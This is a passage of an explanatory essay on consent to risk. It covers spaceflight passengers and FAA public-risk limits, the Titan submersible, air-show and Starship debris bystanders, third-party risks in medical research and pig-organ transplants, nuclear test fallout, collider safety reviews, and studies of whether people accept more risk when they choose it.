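A paying passenger on a rocket may know the danger and freely accept it, yet be unable to do anything about it during the flight. This does not seem to invalidate her consent, since a patient under anaesthetic can validly consent to surgery without having any control over the surgeon. Control is still valuable, because a pilot who hears an engine running rough can turn back, which lowers the risk and lets the pilot reconsider whether to accept it. The passenger has to accept the risk of the whole flight at once, based on what other people have told her, so she depends more on accurate information.

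US regulations in eCFR require a spaceflight operator to describe in writing to each passenger every known hazard that could kill or seriously injure her, and to warn her that there are also unknown hazards. The operator must disclose how often the vehicle has flown, what accidents it has had, and how many people have died or been seriously injured on all human spaceflights. After a chance to ask questions, the passenger must sign and date a consent that names the vehicle and states that she understands the risk and is aboard voluntarily.

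Even a passenger who consents to the risk cannot join the first flight, because the operator must flight-test the vehicle before it carries any passenger. It makes sense to treat pilots and passengers differently, since a crewed prototype needs a pilot, whereas a passenger would add one more possible death and teach the engineers little. A test flight of a commercial spacecraft in 2014 killed one pilot and injured the other, but no customers were aboard.

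In commercial spaceflight, the passenger's consent largely takes the place of safety rules. In 2004 Congress barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches, from regulating the safety of the people on board. The ban was to last eight years, but Congress has extended it several times, and it now runs until 1 January 2028, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations*, updated in November 2026. The FAA may still set rules for crews to protect the public. To protect those on board, it may restrict a design or practice only after that design or practice has caused a serious or fatal injury, or has contributed to an event that posed a high risk of one.

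Supporters call the ban a "learning period" and argue that a young industry should develop its own standards before the government writes binding ones. In April 2025, a committee the FAA convened to gather the industry's views found no urgent need for new rules. But the Congressional Research Service notes that the RAND Corporation recommended in 2023 that Congress let the ban expire, and that the FAA told Congress that year that both it and the industry were ready. The Government Accountability Office has described the industry's progress on human safety standards as slow.

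No commercial spaceflight has killed a tourist or a government astronaut, but, as with the COVID-19 challenge trials, the record is too short to be much evidence about the risk. Passengers cannot inspect the rocket themselves, and the law largely prevents the FAA from setting safety standards to protect them, so they have to trust the company selling them the seat.

### The passengers on the Titan

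OceanGate, an American company, took paying customers to the wreck of the *Titanic* in a submersible called Titan. On 18 June 2023 Titan's carbon-fibre hull collapsed at a depth of about 3,350 metres and killed all five people aboard, including the pilot, OceanGate's chief executive Stockton Rush. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) concluded that the disaster was preventable. No government or recognised organisation had registered, certified or inspected the vessel. Rush's efforts to present it as indestructible had given passengers and regulators "a false sense of safety".

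The passengers had signed waivers. David Pogue, a journalist who had joined an earlier expedition, read part of one on CBS in 2022. It described the vessel as experimental and uncertified, and mentioned the possibility of death. This is close to the notice US law requires for space passengers, and it would have been true. But according to Fox News' *Damning details revealed in OceanGate submersible final report*, the investigators found that OceanGate had not fully informed the passengers about how experimental the engineering was or about earlier warning signs. 6abc's *Titan submersible implosion final report critical of CEO's inadequate oversight* quotes their finding that Rush had falsely claimed large safety margins and misled customers about testing. So even passengers who knew they could die in Titan had not necessarily agreed to dive in a hull whose recorded strain had changed after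 an earlier incident.

OceanGate could not have given its customers a reliable figure for the risk. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169*, published in 2026, concludes that the company did not know how long the hull would survive repeated dives to that depth. It had never checked that the finished hull matched the values its designers had assumed. It relied on an acoustic system to warn of a coming failure, but had not shown that the warning would arrive in time for the submersible to surface. The company could have told customers all of this, and anyone who still wanted to go could have given valid consent.

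Rush shared the danger, as the Nuremberg Code's exception requires of researchers, but like Pettenkofer he misjudged it, and he had dismissed repeated warnings from people who understood it better. Being the pilot did not protect him either. Titan sent its last automatic position report about one second before it imploded.

OceanGate also called its customers "mission specialists". Salina Post (2025) reports that investigators found this was a way to avoid the rules for small passenger vessels, and that former mission specialists said they had come purely for the ride. The label suggested that customers had the knowledge and responsibility of an expedition's crew, but it gave them neither. The dive also endangered the crews of the 11 ships and four aircraft that searched the Atlantic for the people aboard.

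### The spectators at Farnborough

On 6 September 1952 the test pilot John Derry flew a prototype jet fighter, the de Havilland DH.110, at the Farnborough air show in southern England. As he turned towards the crowd, the aircraft broke up, and one of its engines fell on a hillside packed with spectators. The accident killed Derry, his observer, Anthony Richards, and 29 people on the ground, and injured about 60 others.

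The spectators had chosen to come, knowing that fast jets sometimes killed their pilots, so they had more choice than a family living under a flight path. But buying a ticket to watch a dangerous flight does not mean agreeing to share its danger. The spectators could reasonably assume that the organisers had kept the aircraft far enough away, and they knew much less than Derry about how a prototype might fail. In response to the crash, the British authorities made display aircraft keep further from the crowd.

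People outside the airfield have even less choice. In 2015 a vintage jet at the Shoreham air show, also in southern England, crashed on a main road beyond the airfield and killed 11 men. Some of them were only driving past.

Farnborough also shows why it matters how a regulator measures risk to the public. The crash killed 29 of about 120,000 spectators, so each spectator had only about a 1 in 4,000 chance of dying in it, while the two men aboard had almost no chance of surviving. Yet it killed more than 14 times as many people on the ground as in the air. A regulator who looked only at each spectator's risk would have missed most of the harm, while one who looked only at total deaths might have let a few people face an extreme risk.

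### Limits on risk to the public

US law, in eCFR's *§ 91.305 Flight test areas*, allows ordinary test flights only over open water or sparsely populated areas with light air traffic. The rule sets no acceptable probability of a crash, and it protects people on the ground whether or not the aircraft is safe.

Rockets are harder to keep away from people, so the FAA also sets numerical limits. Under eCFR's *Subpart C—Safety Requirements*, no member of the public may face more than a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of death or serious injury from a launch. A crew member with a 1 in 100 chance of death faces a risk 10,000 times that limit, and the gap in the risk of death alone is wider because the public's limit includes injuries.

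A second limit caps the expected number of casualties among the public as a whole at 1 in 10,000 per launch. If 100 people each faced the maximum individual risk, the launch would reach this limit. If a launch exposed a town of 20,000 people equally, each person's risk could be no more than 1 in 200 million. The individual limit stops an operator from concentrating danger on a few people, but without the collective limit the operator could still spread a small danger over very many.

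The flight over the town described at the start of this comparison would exceed both limits, if they applied to aircraft. Each household's risk of 1 in 500,000 is twice the individual limit. With two people in each house, the expected number of casualties would be 0.02, 200 times the collective limit.

These limits do not count the people aboard. A single pilot with a 1 in 100 chance of death would add 0.01 expected casualties, 100 times the limit for the public as a whole, so nobody could fly such a prototype if the pilot counted. The regulations also set a separate limit for people who work at neighbouring launch operations. Each of them may face a risk of up to 1 in 100,000, ten times the limit for a member of the public. These workers have chosen a workplace where rockets are a known hazard, though they have not agreed to the particular launch.

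The people aboard may have to accept extra danger to protect those below. The regulations require spacecraft pilots to train in steering the vehicle away from the public if the crew has to abandon it. An operator can also help prevent a disaster on the ground by being able to abort a flight, which on many uncrewed rockets means cutting the engines or blowing up the vehicle. The FAA Aerospace Rulemaking Committee's *SpARC450 Recommendation Report* points out that explosives are poorly suited to a vehicle with people inside.

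The limits apply to each launch separately, so they do not cap the total risk over a year. ProPublica reports that the FAA has allowed SpaceX to launch Starship up to 25 times a year from Texas. A neighbour who faced the maximum risk every time would have a 1 in 40,000 chance of becoming a casualty each year. The FAA expects 10,000 licensed launches and re-entries a year by 2035 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules*). If each reached the collective limit, the public should expect about one casualty a year. Most would probably fall below the limit, but growth on this scale weakens one of the original arguments for it. The International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety, which recommended the same limits, wanted criteria under which nobody would statistically expect a public casualty for many years.

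The industry would like higher risk limits. The FAA Aerospace Rulemaking Committee, whose members included launch operators, asked the FAA to consider raising them, partly because launches have become more important to the economy. It noted that the limits date from standards that federal launch sites adopted more than 15 years ago. The FAA had suggested another approach to the committee, an annual risk "budget" for the whole industry in proportion to its value to the nation. Such a budget could control the build-up of risk, which the present limits do not cover, but the benefit to the nation would not replace the consent of the people under the flight path.

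In November 2026 the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Supercharges American Dominance in Commercial Space* announced proposals to loosen and clarify the rules on aborting flights. Another proposal would let operators account for the possibility that a spacecraft may break up during an uncontrolled re-entry when they assess whether it could hurt many people at once. The department said these changes would reduce regulatory burden without compromising safety, and it plans a larger overhaul in 2027. As announced, the proposals do not change the individual and collective risk limits.

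### Starship debris over the Caribbean

SpaceX launched Starship on its seventh test flight on 16 January 2025, with nobody aboard. The company lost contact with the upper stage about eight and a half minutes into the flight and believed that a fire had led to the break-up (Via Satellite, 2025). Debris fell near the Turks and Caicos Islands, a British territory in the Caribbean. The FAA received no reports of injuries but said it was working to confirm reports of property damage there (CBS News).

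The FAA activated an emergency no-fly zone, and dozens of airliners changed course. ProPublica analyzed flight-tracking data and found that several planes were inside the projected debris zone when the rocket exploded. Others began to run low on fuel while they waited for the airspace to reopen. At least one declared an emergency and crossed the no-fly zone to reach an airport.

"It's an experimental vehicle," a SpaceX spokesman said afterwards, according to Smithsonian magazine. That would be a good answer to a test pilot who had agreed to fly it, but it is a poor one to an airline passenger who had agreed only to the ordinary risks of her own flight. SpaceX also said that Starship had stayed within its designated launch area. This matters for whether the company followed its licence, but the people on the islands and in the planes had not agreed to the terms of that licence.

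Taking the crew off a prototype usually makes test flights much safer. Everyone still at risk is then a bystander rather than someone who agreed to fly. The airline pilots were skilled and controlled their own aircraft, but they had little warning of where the debris would fall.

A second Starship broke up over the Caribbean in March 2025. Before the next launch, in May, the FAA closed more airspace in advance, which let airlines plan around the danger. In January 2026 the agency issued its first safety alert to airlines about launches and re-entries. It warned that debris could fall where it does not set up no-fly zones, such as ocean airspace without radar coverage, and urged operators to carry enough fuel for delays. Airlines and their passengers therefore bear part of the burden of avoiding a danger created by someone else's experiment.

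## Experiments that endanger bystanders

The airline passengers near Starship had no part in the experiment that endangered them. In medicine, experiments often endanger outsiders through the volunteer. Some years before 2007, doctors at the University of Wisconsin wanted to transplant a monkey's liver into a patient dying of liver failure. They expected the patient's body to reject it, but hoped it would work until a human liver became available. The patient had little to lose, but there was concern that the liver might introduce a new infectious disease into humans.

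The transplant patient could consent to their own exposure to a monkey virus, but not to the exposure of nurses or fellow bus passengers. Consent also does little to protect bystanders in practice. Volunteers tend to refuse experiments that look too dangerous, which gives researchers a reason to make the experiments safer. But a dying patient has much less reason to refuse a transplant that mainly endangers other people.

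### What review boards have to consider

In the United States, an institutional review board must approve most research on people. The philosopher Daniel Hausman reports in *Third-Party Risks in Research* (2007) that once the Wisconsin board knew others had been warned of the danger of infection, it considered only the risks to the patient. This followed the federal criteria, which concern risks to subjects.

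US research regulations mention outsiders in only two places, according to *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022) by SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health secretary. Boards must have procedures for reporting unexpected problems that involve risks to "subjects or others", and they must consider the fetus in research on pregnant women. *Regulating impact on bystanders in clinical trials*, a review of other codes, found that some give bystanders little consideration while others protect them more than they protect participants.

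The Tuskegee syphilis study endangered people who were not its subjects, because the untreated men could infect their partners. From 1975 the US government made reparations to 22 wives, 17 children and two grandchildren who had probably caught the disease as a result.

Hausman agrees that someone should protect bystanders but thinks review boards are the wrong bodies to do it. They do not make policy and have no formal way to coordinate their decisions. They do not review research on plants, animals or nanotechnology, which can also endanger the public. Protecting bystanders may also conflict with protecting subjects. Bystanders who have not consented need stricter protection than subjects who have, and a board that handled both would probably apply the same standard to both. Hausman wants representative institutions to set the rules, so that those at risk have some say.

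The bioethicist Jonathan Kimmelman takes the opposite view in *Why IRBs should protect bystanders in human research* (2020). Research ethics usually treats a study as what Kimmelman calls a "refereed transaction", an agreement between a researcher and a volunteer that a committee checks for fairness. This makes it easy to overlook people who are not party to the agreement. The two men still disagreed at a workshop held by OHRP (2021), the federal office that oversees US rules on human research.

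Hausman is right that bystanders need a different standard, but one body can apply two standards. The FAA already sets separate risk limits for the public and for workers at neighbouring launch sites. Hausman also admitted that the representative institutions he wanted did not yet exist. Until they do, if a board ignores bystanders, there may be nobody else to consider them.

SACHRP agreed with Kimmelman, but advised boards to consider risks to outsiders only if the risks exceed the ordinary risks of daily life, are foreseeable and follow directly from the research. If a volunteer infects a relative, the board should count the illness, but not a rare reaction the relative then has to some other drug. Boards could leave technical questions to specialists, such as the biosafety committees that review work with dangerous organisms.

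### By what standard

One possible standard is that an experiment may expose bystanders to no more than the minimal risk of daily life. A panel that considered whether researchers could deliberately infect volunteers with Zika set an even stricter one. Zika spreads through mosquitoes and sex and can damage a fetus. The panel held that researchers must reduce the risks to third parties to "near-zero", because third parties generally cannot know about such risks, protect themselves or consent.

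The panel also concluded that such a trial could be justified in principle but not at that time, because it was unclear that the trial would speed up a vaccine enough (The Hastings Center summarises its findings). Members of the panel argued more generally, in *Bystander risk, social value, and ethics of human research* (Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues, 2018), that existing oversight deals poorly with bystanders and with studies whose benefit to society depends on circumstances. They wanted research funders to send difficult proposals to a special group of ethicists, scientists, clinicians, policy experts and patient representatives. According to UW Newsroom's *Clinical trials’ ethical liability*, the warning signs would be a substantial risk to bystanders who cannot protect themselves, and a contentious risk combined with a highly uncertain social value.

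Almost any trial affects outsiders, if only by adding traffic, as Steel (2026) points out in *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?*. Asking every bystander for consent would respect their claims most directly, but if each had the rights of a research subject, any one of them could stop the trial before it began or at any time afterwards (the veto problem). Steel replies that nobody has a general right to refuse all risks from other people, since every driver slightly endangers pedestrians without asking them.

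Steel thinks researchers in a democracy usually have the community's permission already, because they follow laws that the community can change. But he also notes that US regulations set no specific limit on the risk a study may impose on bystanders. If a legislature has never considered a risk, it has given only very weak permission to impose it.

### Pig organs and animal viruses

Xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs into people, raises the same problem on a larger scale. The potential benefit is large. More than 800,000 Americans have end-stage kidney disease, but surgeons in the US performed only 28,000 kidney transplants in 2024, according to the biotechnology company eGenesis. Five patients have received its pig kidneys since March 2024, and the company expects to begin a 33-patient trial in early 2027.

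A rival company, United Therapeutics, already has trials under way. Surgeons at NYU Langone Health performed the first transplant in its EXPAND trial of gene-edited pig kidneys, planned for about 50 patients. Clinical Trials Finder's *Study to Evaluate the Safety and Efficacy of the GGTA1 KO Thymokidney* lists a second 50-patient trial sponsored by the company, with a start date of June 2026. In May 2026, United Therapeutics (2026) announced that US regulators had also cleared a trial of pig hearts. That trial will begin with up to two patients, and the company must give regulators at least 12 weeks of data on the first before the second transplant.

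The evidence on infection is mostly encouraging. All pigs carry retroviruses in their DNA, and some of these viruses can infect certain human cells in the laboratory. *Global Consultation for Clinical Xenotransplantation* (Hawthorne, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) reports that no trial has transmitted one of them, and that early patients who received organs from carefully screened pigs have shown no sign of infecting anyone else. The company eGenesis inactivates the viruses in its donor pigs.

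But screening has already failed once. The first living patient to receive a pig heart also received a pig virus, which contributed to his death. The virologist Denner (2026), in *Is There an Ethical Dilemma in Xenotransplantation?*, blames an unsuitable test and says the right methods had existed since 2016. This virus does not infect human cells, so it could not have started an epidemic. The failure is still evidence about how reliably hospitals and companies apply the precautions that everyone else depends on.

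Nobody can show that the risk meets a minimal-risk or near-zero standard, because the harm could be catastrophic and its probability is unknown. Weighing the risk against the trials' social value favours the trials more, provided researchers reduce the danger as far as they can and proceed slowly. However, a 12-week pause would be too short to detect a virus that, like HIV, can take years to make people ill, which is one reason researchers want to monitor recipients for life.

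### A promise to be monitored for life

Participants in the pig-heart trial will have 24 weeks of close follow-up, then screening for animal infections for life. Veeva's *Study to Evaluate the Safety and Efficacy of the 10 GE Xenokidney* describes the same arrangement for the EXPAND kidney trial. According to a consensus statement summarised in *What does it take to consent to islet cell xenotransplantation?*, a consent form for such a transplant should also cover possible quarantine, the education of partners and relatives, and agreement to an autopsy.

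A transplant recipient who used the normal right to withdraw from research might spread an infection before anyone noticed it. Some writers therefore propose a Ulysses contract, an advance agreement that the patient cannot revoke. Denner objects that these contracts come from psychiatry, where they let patients plan for a time when illness will impair their judgement. A transplant recipient who changes their mind years later may be rational.

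Denner thinks the dilemma barely exists, because recipients need drugs to suppress their immune systems and regular care to stay alive, so they will keep seeing their doctors. If they stop taking the drugs, they will lose the organ and die, and will no longer endanger anyone.

Some patients can survive the loss of a pig kidney, though the same may not be true of a pig heart. Two of eGenesis's five recipients have since received human kidneys. One of them, Tim Andrews, lived with a pig kidney for about nine months before surgeons removed it, and he received a human kidney 82 days later. Someone in his position could still carry an infection from the pig organ. A patient may also accept medical care but refuse the tests that mainly protect other people.

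Denner's opponents, including the ethicists Christopher Bobier and Daniel Hurst, ask whether medicine is ready for xenotransplantation at all if the public danger is great enough to require lifelong monitoring. Separating research from public health would be better than requiring an irrevocable promise. A patient could leave the study at any time, and the state could still require tests or isolation if it had evidence of a dangerous infection, as it can for tuberculosis. The need to protect others would justify these measures, whatever the patient had signed. This approach would work only if doctors could recognise the infection in time.

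### Asking the people at home

Hawthorne and colleagues' working group on ethics rejected the idea that researchers should ask a patient's spouse for consent before operating, even though a spouse is easy to identify and faces more risk than a stranger. It thought that making a patient's place in a trial depend on a bystander's consent would take the decision away from the patient. It preferred to teach close contacts about the risks, symptoms and recommended tests.

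The operation also exposes the patient's spouse to a risk of infection, so the patient's authority over their own body is not enough to decide whether it should go ahead. But a right to refuse would let the spouse deny the patient a possibly life-saving operation. A spouse who has been told of the danger can instead take precautions or live elsewhere for a time, though that choice may be painful and a child in the household does not have it. The spouse's consent also would not cover anyone the spouse later infects.

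Hospitals can ask more of their staff. Northwestern University's *Institutional Biosafety Committee Review Meeting Minutes* (2025) record that workers who directly handle a pig kidney in EXPAND must agree to join a programme that tests for pig pathogens. The protection for the public was procedural. The university gave notice of the meeting and received no comments. Six committee members, including two local people unaffiliated with the university, voted unanimously to approve the study in a meeting of about half an hour. Such a committee is not much like the representative institutions that Hausman had in mind.

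### Castle Bravo

The people around a transplant patient can at least be told of the risk, but weapons tests endangered people whom the experimenters had decided not to inform. On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, in a test called Castle Bravo. The bomb's designers had predicted a yield of about 6 megatons, equivalent to 6 million tonnes of TNT, but the actual yield was 15 megatons. They had expected lithium-7, which made up most of the bomb's lithium, to contribute little. The yield was higher because the lithium-7 produced tritium, which fed the fusion reaction.

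Fallout reached 82 people on Rongelap and neighbouring Ailinginae, more than 150 on Utirik, and 28 American servicemen on Rongerik. It also covered a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, whose radio operator died that September. The Americans evacuated the Rongelap islanders about two days after the fallout. The islanders suffered burns, vomiting and hair loss, and most of those who were young children at the time later developed thyroid growths.

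The error in the yield was only part of the reason the islanders were harmed. The Americans had moved the Rongelap people away before much smaller tests in 1946, but did not do so in 1954. Hours before the explosion, forecasters reported that some winds were turning towards inhabited islands, but the commanders went ahead. Within days, American doctors were studying the injured islanders as research subjects, without the consent that research ethics would now require.

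In 1954 the United States was testing nuclear bombs in the Marshall Islands, which it administered as a United Nations trust territory. The islanders could not vote for the American government. That April they petitioned the UN to stop the tests, or at least to require better precautions, but the tests continued.

Under an agreement that took effect in 1986, the United States provided 150 million dollars to settle all claims from its tests in the islands. A tribunal set up under the agreement later awarded more than 2 billion dollars, most of it for damage to land, but ran out of money before paying most of the total. Full payment would have compensated the islanders for a wrong, but it would not have counted as their permission for the test, because nobody had offered them a price they could refuse.

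### New Mexico's downwinders

Americans living near the Trinity test, the first nuclear explosion, were not warned before it took place in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. Some lived within 20 miles of the site. The army had soldiers ready to evacuate nearby communities but moved nobody, and told the public that the blast was an accident at an ammunition store. In 2020, researchers at the National Cancer Institute estimated that the fallout had probably caused several hundred cancers.

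In the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of 1990, Congress acknowledged that the government had "involuntarily subjected" people to an increased risk of disease for the sake of national security, and apologised to them. The act compensated people with certain cancers who had lived downwind of the later Nevada tests, but not those who had lived downwind of Trinity. The government stopped accepting claims under the act in 2024.

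Congress revived and extended the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act in a law signed on 4 July 2025, almost eighty years after the Trinity test. People who lived in New Mexico for at least a year between September 1944 and November 1962, and who developed one of the listed cancers, can now claim 100,000 dollars. Surviving relatives can claim for someone who has died. The deadline is the end of 2027.

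Claimants do not have to prove that fallout caused their illness. This is sensible, because doctors usually cannot tell a cancer caused by radiation from one that would have occurred anyway. But compensation is a limited substitute for consent, because the government pays many people whom the test did not harm, and many victims died long before they could claim.

Wartime secrecy prevented officials from asking the residents for permission, but they could still have moved people under the cover story they had already prepared. Even if military necessity justified the test, it would not by itself justify leaving families under the fallout.

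### Igniting the atmosphere

Before the Trinity test, physicists considered whether a nuclear explosion might kill everyone. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that the heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to spread the reaction around the world. Hans Bethe soon calculated that this could not happen, because the heated air would lose energy as radiation faster than fusion could supply it.

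Ignition of the atmosphere by an atomic bomb would have been a shared-fate risk, one that harms everyone exposed or no one. Arthur Compton, a senior leader of the bomb project, said in 1959 that he would have stopped the work if the chance of disaster had exceeded about three in a million. Bethe denied that there had been any such chance. If the probability had been three in a million, the expected deaths in a world of some 2.3 billion people would have been about 7,000.

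The surviving technical report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* by Konopinski, Marvin and Teller, dates from August 1946, a year after the test. It found a self-spreading reaction unlikely at any temperature but recommended further work, because the argument was complicated and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

A handful of scientists and officials settled the question in secret. They shared the danger, but this gave them no authority to accept it for everyone else. Their best defence was the fear that Germany would build the bomb first, but Germany had surrendered two months before the test. If the reaction was impossible, they imposed no risk of this kind and needed nobody's permission, but that depended on their calculation being right.

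### Particle colliders

Half a century later, some people feared that particle colliders could destroy the Earth. Collisions might create strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert everything they touched into the same kind of matter, or microscopic black holes that might grow. In 1999 the director of Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York asked four physicists to review such dangers before the laboratory's new collider started running. CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, published a similar review of its Large Hadron Collider in 2008.

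Both reviews relied partly on evidence from cosmic rays, which have struck the Earth and Moon for billions of years, often with more energy than a collider can produce, without destroying either. CERN's reviewers estimated that the cosmic-ray collisions that had already occurred on Earth were equivalent to about 100,000 of the collider's research programmes.

Cosmic rays hitting the Earth are an imperfect comparison for collider experiments, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would probably fly straight through the Earth, whereas one made by two beams colliding head-on might move slowly enough to be trapped. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano therefore studied white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast black holes and have survived for very long periods. Their survival is also better evidence than the Earth's, because nobody would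 be here to observe the Earth's destruction.

Another team of physicists had calculated in 1999 that the risk from strangelets at Brookhaven was below 1 in 50 million. Adrian Kent pointed out in *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes* (2004) that this bound alone allowed for 120 expected deaths in a world of six billion people. A risk of 1 in 50 million would easily meet the FAA's individual limit for rocket launches. But a launch that might kill all eight billion people alive today would meet the collective limit of 1 expected casualty in 10,000 launches only if the chance of that were no more than 1 in 80 trillion.

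CERN answered to its 20 member states, so their citizens had some indirect say, but most of the people exposed to the risk had none. In 2008 opponents asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the collider. The judge dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, and an appeals court later held that the fear of destruction was too speculative to give the plaintiff the right to sue.

### When the calculation may be wrong

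A bound of one in a billion is only as reliable as the argument behind it. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg calculate the total probability of disaster by adding two products. The first is the probability of disaster if the argument is sound, multiplied by the chance that it is sound. The second is the probability of disaster if the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance that it is flawed.

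Suppose physicists calculate a one-in-a-billion risk that an experiment will kill everyone, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that their argument contains a serious error. If it does, suppose the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000. The possibility of error then adds a risk of 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the calculated figure. With eight billion people exposed, expected deaths rise from 8 to about 808.

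Those inputs are invented, and the probability of disaster given a flawed argument is especially hard to estimate. A flawed safety argument does not make a machine dangerous, and almost no experiment could destroy the world even if its safety review were worthless. But the chance that the argument is flawed can be much larger than the calculated risk. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord notes that the bomb physicists made two major thermonuclear calculations and got the one about the atmosphere right and the one about lithium wrong. He concludes that their record was too poor to risk humanity's future on, not that the atmosphere had an even chance of igniting.

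Several independent arguments therefore give more assurance than greater precision in a single one. The collider reviews were stronger than the Trinity calculation here because they combined theory with observations of the Moon and stars. They were weaker on the independence of the reviewers, since four of the five people who wrote CERN's 2008 review worked at CERN. In 2000 the physicist Francesco Calogero had proposed that one team should try in earnest to prove such an experiment dangerous while another assessed it objectively. Critics with a reason to look for mistakes would reduce the chance of a flawed argument, which accounts for about 99 per cent of the risk in the example above.

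## Whether people accept more risk when they choose it

American launch rules protect the public far more strictly than the crew, and Hausman wanted bystanders to have stronger protection than research subjects. Both standards fit the common belief that people will accept much more danger if they choose it than if someone else imposes it. The best-known estimate comes from the American engineer Chauncey Starr, who concluded in *Social benefit versus technological risk* (*Science*, 1969) that the public will accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones.

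### Starr's factor of 1,000

Starr used a revealed-preference method, which infers what people want from what they have done, instead of asking them which risks they would accept. He assumed that society had reached, by trial and error, acceptable balances between the benefits of technology and the deaths it causes, so he could find those balances in accident statistics. He also had to assume that people's preferences would last long enough to guide decisions about later technologies.

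For each activity, Starr compared the benefit to the average person, in dollars a year, with the chance of death per hour of exposure. Dividing a yearly risk by the hours of exposure gives the hourly risk. For example, in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), puts the risk of death from five hours of solo rock climbing every weekend at about 1 in 100 a year. That is 260 hours of climbing, so the risk is about 1 in 26,000 per hour.

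Measuring risk by the hour makes a constant imposed risk look especially small. Suppose a factory exposes a neighbour who never leaves home to a 1 in 10,000 risk of death a year. The climber's risk is 100 times greater per year but about 3,400 times greater per hour, because the neighbour is in danger for all 8,760 hours a year. *Science, Values, & Risk* gives another example of a comparison that depends on the measure. Between 1950 and 1970, coal mining became much safer per ton of coal but slightly more dangerous per employee.

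When Starr plotted risk against benefit, the risk people accepted seemed to rise with the cube of the benefit, and the curve for voluntary activities lay about 1,000 times higher than the curve for involuntary ones. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, fitted new curves to the same data. In their fit, accepted risk rose with roughly the square of the benefit for voluntary activities and with about the sixth power for involuntary ones. Because the slopes differ so much, the curves cross, and the ratio between them depends on the size of the benefit. Past the crossing point, people would appear to accept more risk when they had not chosen it. Otway and Cohen concluded that any numerical ratio based on these data would be speculative.

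Starr's curve for involuntary risks was based on only four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. He had assigned no benefit to natural hazards, so he had to place that point arbitrarily. Counting driving and airline travel as involuntary is also odd, since many people can decline a particular trip.

The data point for electricity was also uncertain. Starr estimated that Americans would be about $1,000 a person poorer each year without electric power, and he used that figure as the benefit. Otway and Cohen noted that the total output of the electricity, gas and sanitation industries was only about $100 a person. If accepted risk rises with the cube of the benefit, a benefit ten times smaller corresponds to an accepted risk 1,000 times smaller. Using the lower figure would therefore move electricity onto the voluntary curve.

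Otway and Cohen still thought that people accept risks more readily when they have some control over the outcome and can avoid the exposure. Starr's data are compatible with that view but far too weak to support a factor of 1,000.

### Asking people directly

In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and their colleagues tried a different method and asked people what they thought. Their participants were Oregon members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and the members' husbands. In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) describe that study and their close replication of it, which they ran in 2013 with 75 American adults recruited online.

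In both studies, participants judged 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles, skiing, surgery, handguns, pesticides and nuclear power. Some participants estimated each item's benefit to society, while others estimated its risk of death. Everyone then said whether the present risk was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer or riskier the item should be. Finally, they rated each item on nine seven-point scales for how voluntary, immediate, controllable, new, catastrophic, dreaded and deadly the risk was, and how well scientists and exposed people understood it.

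In the 1978 study, participants judged about half the time that an activity should be safer. This counts against Starr's assumption that society's existing balances between risk and benefit were acceptable. Participants allowed somewhat more risk where they saw more benefit, as Starr would have predicted. But how voluntary an activity was had almost no relation to how risky they thought it was (a correlation of 0.08, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Perceived risk was much more closely related to dread and to the chance that an accident would be fatal.

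That result does not refute Starr, because perceiving a risk is different from accepting it. Someone might think skiing and living beside a chemical plant are equally dangerous but object only to the plant. However, *Facts and Fears* (2009), a summary of later work by Slovic and colleagues, suggests that people may demand strict standards for involuntary risks because of other features these risks often have, such as the potential for catastrophe.

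Nuclear power shows how these features overlap. The 2013 participants rated it the least voluntary of the 30 items, and also as hard to control, catastrophic and dreaded. The table compares their average ratings for four items. The last column shows how many times safer they thought each item should be. It gives ranges because participants who had first judged risks gave different answers from those who had first judged benefits.

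| Item | Involuntary (1–7) | Controllable (1–7) | Catastrophic (1–7) | Dreaded (1–7) | Times safer it should be |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skiing | 1.6 | 5.1 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 7 to 12 |
| Motor vehicles | 3.0 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 2.6 | 5 to 8 |
| Pesticides | 4.6 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 3.7 | about 1 (no change) |
| Nuclear power | 5.1 | 2.2 | 6.0 | 5.3 | 2.5 to 2.7 |

Participants wanted a larger improvement in skiing, the most voluntary item, than in nuclear power, and were content with pesticides as they were. Under Starr's rule, they should have been strictest about the least voluntary risks, at the bottom of the table. The sample was small, so a few extreme answers may have distorted the averages. Participants also judged the total risk to society, whereas Starr had calculated the risk to one person per hour. Even so, the results give no sign that people generally accept much more risk when they choose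 it.

Fox-Glassman and Weber found some evidence that choice affects how risky an activity seems. When they held the other eight characteristics constant, each point towards "involuntary" was associated with about 10 more points of perceived risk, on a scale where average scores ranged from 17 to 77. But such estimates are unreliable with only 30 items and nine overlapping characteristics. The same analysis implausibly implied that activities seem riskier when people can control them.

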